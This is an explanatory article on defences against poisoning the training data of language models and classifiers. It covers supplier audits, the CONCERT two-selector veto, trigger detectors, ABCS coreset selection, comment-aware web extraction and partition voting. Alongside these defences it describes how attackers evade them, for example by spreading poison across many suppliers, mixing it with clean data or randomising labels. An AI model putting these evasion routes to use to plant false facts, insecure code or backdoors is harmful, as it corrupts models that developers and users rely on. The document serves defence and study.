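A poisoned record written to pass a selector may look ordinary, but a batch of them can be detected by its unusually high scores. Suppose a supplier writes 16 drafts of every record and submits the one that scores highest. If the drafts score like the rest of the pool, a submitted record has a 1 in 65,536 chance of falling below the pool's median, because all 16 drafts would have to fall below it. A batch of 1,000 such records would probably contain none from the bottom half of the pool's scores, while an ordinary batch would contain about 500.

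Tailored records may also get very different scores from different selectors. DEITA kept all of the insecure code that Ren and colleagues tested, and IFD kept none of it. Their defence, CONCERT, uses both signs. It checks whether the selector picks any supplier's records more often than chance would explain, then repeats the selection with a second selector that can reject records the first one chose. Neither step needs labelled examples of poison or a model that recognises harmful content.

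### Auditing the suppliers

The audit needs provenance, a record of which supplier each example came from. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 records, 1,000 of them from one supplier, and the selector keeps 1,500. If that supplier's records are no better or worse than anyone else's, selection resembles drawing 1,500 balls from a bag of 10,000 in which 1,000 are red. The number of red balls drawn follows the hypergeometric distribution. Its mean is

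n × k / N = 1,000 × 1,500 / 10,000 = 150,

where N is the size of the pool, n is the number of records from the supplier and k is the number the selector keeps. The standard deviation is

√(n × (k/N) × (1 − k/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1)) = 10.7.

The count would rarely exceed 180 by chance. If the selector kept 91% of the supplier's records, as IFD did with the tailored refusals, the count would be 910, which is 71 standard deviations above the mean.

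An attacker can make the pattern harder to see by splitting the records among many accounts. The audit calculates the probability that a supplier would do at least this well by chance. When there are thousands of suppliers, a few will do very well by luck, so the developer needs stronger evidence. The Holm correction, the stricter of the two that Ren and colleagues use, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of suppliers when it tests the most extreme result. The table applies it to the same pool, assuming all suppliers are the same size.

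| Records per supplier | Suppliers | Records kept from one supplier | Probability by chance | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 910 | practically zero | 1 in 200 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 40,000 | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 15% | 1 in 200,000 | No |

The audit still detects poison split into batches of ten, but it can never flag a supplier with five records or fewer, even if the selector keeps them all. It would therefore miss someone who plants one comment on each of thousands of websites, if the developer treats each website as a supplier.

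A supplier can also hide poisoned records by mixing them with good data. If 20 poisoned records are mixed with 980 ordinary ones, the filter might select 18 of the poisoned records and 147 of the others. That total of 165 is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

Ren and colleagues found that the audit was highly effective against a single poisoned source, but its detection rate fell quickly as the poison was spread across more sources. With six suppliers, the Holm version had a detection rate of 28.5% for false facts and 17.25% for insecure code. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which allows a small share of flags to be false alarms, raised these rates to 48.25% and 33.83%. The six suppliers probably also held clean records, since a supplier with only poison would have stood out at that size.

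### When an over-selected supplier is honest

The audit might also flag a careful publisher, because far more of its records than average may be selected. If the selector keeps 500 of its 1,000 records, the count is 33 standard deviations above the mean, which is enough to trigger the flag. Honest suppliers may also score their own drafts and discard the weak ones, so a batch with no low scores is evidence that the supplier optimised it, but not that the supplier is malicious.

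Ren and colleagues estimated the audit's false-alarm rate by randomly shuffling records among suppliers of equal size. In 1,000 simulations, the Holm version flagged at least one supplier 2.9% to 5.1% of the time. But shuffling removes any real differences in quality between suppliers, so these figures do not measure how often the audit would flag an honest supplier with unusually good data, which could happen often in a real market.

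Excluding flagged suppliers automatically would throw away some of the best data, so the researchers treat a flag as a reason for review and recommend that the review consider the supplier's general quality. A reviewer who reads 30 selected records should notice if most of them refuse harmless requests. Spotting plausible false facts or a single unsafe line in a long program would take more expertise.

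### Giving a second selector a veto

The other half of CONCERT needs only scores, so it still works when the developer has no reliable record of suppliers. It converts each selector's scores into percentile ranks, with 0% as the best, and gives each record the worse of its two ranks:

g(x) = max(rank from selector 1, rank from selector 2).

It then keeps the k records with the lowest values of g. Suppose a useful answer about bread ranks at 12% with one selector and 20% with the other, while an insecure program ranks at 1% and 70%. The bread answer gets a combined rank of 20% and the program gets 70%, so the program places behind the bread answer despite its better rank with the first selector.

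Averaging the ranks would be less strict, because a very good score could offset a bad one. When Ren and colleagues tried this on the 93 insecure code records, seven passed, compared with none under the veto.

The method guarantees that both selectors rank every selected record above a common level, but that level can be looser than the original cutoff. If the two rankings are unrelated and the budget is 15%, a record needs to be in the top 39% of both, because 0.39 × 0.39 is about 0.15. The guarantee does not limit how much poison gets through, since poison that both selectors rank highly can still pass.

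The table shows the results of selecting data with CONCERT instead of DEITA alone. "Clean data kept" is the share of DEITA's high-value clean records that remained in the selection.

| Payload | Enrichment, DEITA alone | Enrichment, CONCERT | Clean data kept by CONCERT | Clean data kept by switching selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 6.67 | 0 | 89.5% | 60.1% |
| False facts | 3.59 | 0.67 | 96.2% | 51.4% |

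CONCERT therefore lost about 10% of the high-value clean records in the code experiment and 4% in the false-fact experiment.

Models trained on CONCERT's code selection wrote no insecure programs in 90 tests in any of three training runs. CONCERT protected less fully against false facts. Its enrichment factor of 0.67 at a 15% budget means that about 10% of the poison, or 50 of the 500 false records, still entered training. The damage to truthfulness fell by 75%, but Ren and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so that figure is uncertain.

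CONCERT's effectiveness depends heavily on the second selector, which it picks by finding the one whose rankings correlate least with the first selector's across the whole pool. For the false facts, it chose AlpaGasus from three candidates. IFD, another candidate, would have been a poor choice because it kept as much of that poison as DEITA did. For the code, IFD was the only candidate, so that experiment did not test the rule for choosing a second selector. Two selectors can also rank most records differently and still both tend to keep the same payload. Ren and colleagues found that an arbitrary pair is not necessarily safe, and they did not test CONCERT on refusals.

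A second selector protects against crafted samples because it gives the payload low scores. Requiring two good scores does not in itself make the attacker's search harder, since any rule that keeps 15% of a pool also passes 15% of drafts that resemble the pool. The best of 16 such drafts would pass 93% of the time with one selector or two. Low scores for the payload may explain why CONCERT held up when suppliers ranked their drafts by its combined score, since every draft still carried the payload.

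Running a second selector also takes compute. Scoring 5,500 records took AlpaGasus 0.97 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, compared with 0.069 hours for DEITA. Either amount is trivial next to the compute needed to fine-tune a large model. But at AlpaGasus's rate, scoring the 9.7 billion web documents that remain after deduplication in the Olmo 3 pipeline would take about 1.7 million hours, so a pretraining developer would need a second selector that uses much less compute.

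### Looking for poison inside a trained model

Some detectors train a model on the suspect data and examine its representation of each example, which is a list of numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. *Spectral signatures*, an early method that Fendley and colleagues describe, finds the direction in which these representations vary most across the dataset. Poisoned examples tend to stand out along that direction.

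For example, suppose each representation has only two numbers. Among clean examples, the first has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 4. Poison raises the first number by 10. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the variance of the first number becomes

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75.

The first number now varies most, and the poisoned examples lie at one end of its range. With only 1% poison, the first number's variance is 1.99 and the second number still varies more, so the detector uses a direction unrelated to the poison.

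The method therefore assumes that poison is a major source of variation. This assumption is more plausible for a few thousand pictures of dogs than for web text, which varies in topic, style and format. If 250 of 10 million documents were poisoned, the poison in this example would have to shift the first number by nearly 350, not 10, for that number to vary the most.

Activation clustering relies on a related assumption. It sorts the representations of examples with the same label into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. An attack that makes poisoned and clean representations overlap can defeat both methods, as Qi and colleagues showed for images. Applying either method to a chatbot also requires deciding how to group the training data, because the answers are free text with no fixed set of labels.

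Detectors made for text often look for the trigger instead. Fendley and colleagues describe three widely tested ones:

- ONION removes one word at a time and checks whether the text becomes more fluent. It can find a stray "cf" in a film review, but a trigger made from ordinary grammar, such as a particular type of clause at the start of a sentence, leaves no odd word to remove.
- RAP and STRIP add words to an input and check whether the model's output stays the same. They assume that a trigger affects the output so strongly that the extra words make little difference.

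All three methods are poorly suited to detecting the records that Ren and colleagues crafted, because the false facts and refusals have no trigger and a fluent wrong answer contains no stray word. Attackers have also had time to adapt to such methods. Of the 65 papers on poisoning attacks that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, 35 dealt with whether the poison persists despite defences.

### Poison that a model learns too easily

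A backdoor can be easier to learn than the main task. An image classifier may need many passes through the data to tell cats from dogs, but it quickly learns that a coloured square always means "cat". *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, a 2026 conference paper, uses this difference to choose a coreset, a smaller set of examples that can be used in place of the full dataset.

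The method, ABCS, measures a model's uncertainty about each example by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible labels and p is the probability the model gives to each one. With base-2 logarithms, a model that gives two labels 50% each has an entropy of 1, and one that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.08. ABCS rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 in each pass through the data, then averages them over many passes. The average is more reliable than a single reading, especially late in training, when the model has become confident about clean examples too.

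After 10 warm-up passes, ABCS makes 40 passes in which it trains the model on all the examples and then partly unlearns those the model predicted with the least confidence. The unlearning widens the gap between clean and poisoned examples. ABCS then keeps the examples with the highest average entropy and trains a new model on them from scratch.

The researchers tested ABCS against eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with about 5% of the images poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time. With ABCS, they succeeded 1.8% of the time on average, and the model's accuracy remained at 94.4%. Under the best earlier defence in the comparison, the average success rate was 15.3%, but one of the attacks from Qi and colleagues succeeded 75.4% of the time. ABCS reduced that attack's success rate to 5.7%, although about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images remained in its coreset.

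When only 1% of the images were poisoned, ABCS was slightly more likely to let some through, but the attacks still succeeded less than 5% of the time.

The researchers also tried attacks designed with knowledge of ABCS. For each test, the table shows the highest attack success rate after ABCS and the same attack's rate without it.

| What the attacker did | Success without ABCS | Success with ABCS |
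|---|---|---|
| Poisoned the images that models find hardest | 100% | 11.7% |
| Removed the easier half of the dataset first | 71.9% | 4.4% |
| Mixed four kinds of trigger | 75.6% | 2.1% |
| Gave 10% of the poison random labels | 65.6% | 13.9% |
| Gave 30% of the poison random labels | 34.4% | 15.9% |
| Gave 50% of the poison random labels | 71.3% | 30.0% |

Random labels were the most effective countermeasure. They also weaken the backdoor itself, but a backdoor that still works 30% of the time could be a serious problem. The 50% row shows a higher success rate without a defense because it covers a different attack from the two rows above it.

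A small test on text gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using the poisoning settings reported for SEEP, a 2024 defence built for text. A rare-word trigger worked less often with ABCS than with SEEP (4.9% of the time compared with 7.4%), but a grammatical trigger worked more often (12.7% compared with 10.0%).

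The researchers did not test a model that writes text, and the method may not transfer easily to one. ABCS monitors a model over 50 passes through an image dataset, while a pretrained language model may see most documents only once. More importantly, not all poison is easy to learn. A model may remain uncertain about a false fact because it contradicts the rest of the data, and ABCS keeps the examples the model is most uncertain about. IFD also tends to select difficult records, and selecting by it raised the share of both false facts and refusals.

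### Treating strangers' text differently

A developer can also intervene against planted comments before the page reaches the quality filter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes three untested changes to the pipeline.

The most direct defence is comment-aware extraction, in which the software that converts a page to text recognises comments and either removes them or filters them separately. If it removed nine in ten, an attacker who now needs 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into training would need 1.9 million. But removing comments would also discard useful discussions, and on a question-and-answer site the visitors' posts are the main content.

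Filtering comments separately from articles would preserve more of this material. At present, a bad comment can pass the quality filter because it is scored together with a good article. Scoring the comment alone would prevent this, but it would also give the attacker control over all the text being scored. Tailored wording might then help the attacker, although it did not when Graf and colleagues tested it on whole pages.

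Provenance-aware filtering gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Such pages made up 23% of the pages with comments in one of the study's samples, or about 0.8% of all crawled pages. A developer could exclude them all and lose little data, if the software can identify them. Attackers could respond by creating accounts on other sites.

The third proposal is to compare snapshots of a page from successive crawls and flag comments added since the previous crawl. This would also flag every legitimate new comment, so it is of little use by itself. It could be more useful if the developer held new comments back until the next crawl, which would give moderators time to delete spam. A malicious comment that stayed online that long would still get through, and a page crawled for the first time has no earlier snapshot for comparison.

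Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how often people post and flagging repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found WordPress software on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could reach much of the web. They did not measure how much any of these steps would reduce poisoning. They tested only one cleansing step, paraphrasing, which removed most triggers but left about two-thirds of the planted claims.

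Changes to a file are easier to catch than poison that was there from the start. A developer who compiles a list of web addresses can store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short value computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters it. If someone later buys an expired domain and replaces an image, the new image's hash will not match the stored one. The check will not detect a poisoned comment that was already on the page when the hash was computed.

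NIST and the joint guidance on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website acknowledge that filtering has limits, so developers also need ways to reduce the damage from poisoned data they fail to remove.

### Letting many models vote

Partition aggregation limits the influence of each poisoned example without trying to find it. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every answer. Because each example belongs to only one part, it can change at most one vote.

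Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 on whether a review is positive. Each vote that changes sides narrows the gap by two, so an attacker must change 20 votes to force a tie and 21 to reverse the result. If the attacker adds 19 or fewer poisoned examples, the answer is certain to stay the same, however the attacker writes them. In general, an answer is safe if the number of poisoned examples is less than half the gap between the two leading choices.

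That certainty is lost if an attacker adds just 250 examples and they fall into the 100 parts at random, because they will reach about 92 parts, enough in principle to reverse any vote. But each of those parts would receive only two or three examples on average, which may not be enough to change the model trained on it. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to implant their simple backdoor, almost regardless of the size of the training set. If the same were true of each part, an attacker would need to corrupt 51 models with 250 documents each, a total of 12,750. An attacker who could not choose where the documents went might need about 25,000. None of the studies described here tested this.

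Data selection can weaken the guarantee. If a top-k selector chooses from the whole pool before the developer splits the data, a poisoned record that gets in also pushes out a clean one. The clean record might have gone to a different part, so a single poisoned record can change two votes. In the 70-to-30 example, the guarantee then covers only 9 poisoned records instead of 19. The developer can avoid this by first assigning each record to a part, using a rule that depends only on that record, and then running the selector separately within each part. The selector must also score each record without using data from the other parts.

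This approach is hard to use for large language models. Each model in a group of 100 would be trained on only 1% of the data, and would probably learn much less than a single model trained on all of it. To train each one on the usual amount of data, the developer would have to collect 100 times as much. The developer would also have to run all 100 models to answer each request.

Voting on free text is difficult too. If 100 good models were asked why dough rises, they might give 100 different correct answers, each with one vote. The models could vote on one word at a time, but the guarantee would then apply to each word separately, and changing a single word, such as "not", can alter the rest of the answer. Partition aggregation is much better suited to models that choose from a short list of labels, such as the small classifiers that developers use as filters. It could limit the damage from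 poison in those filters' own training data.
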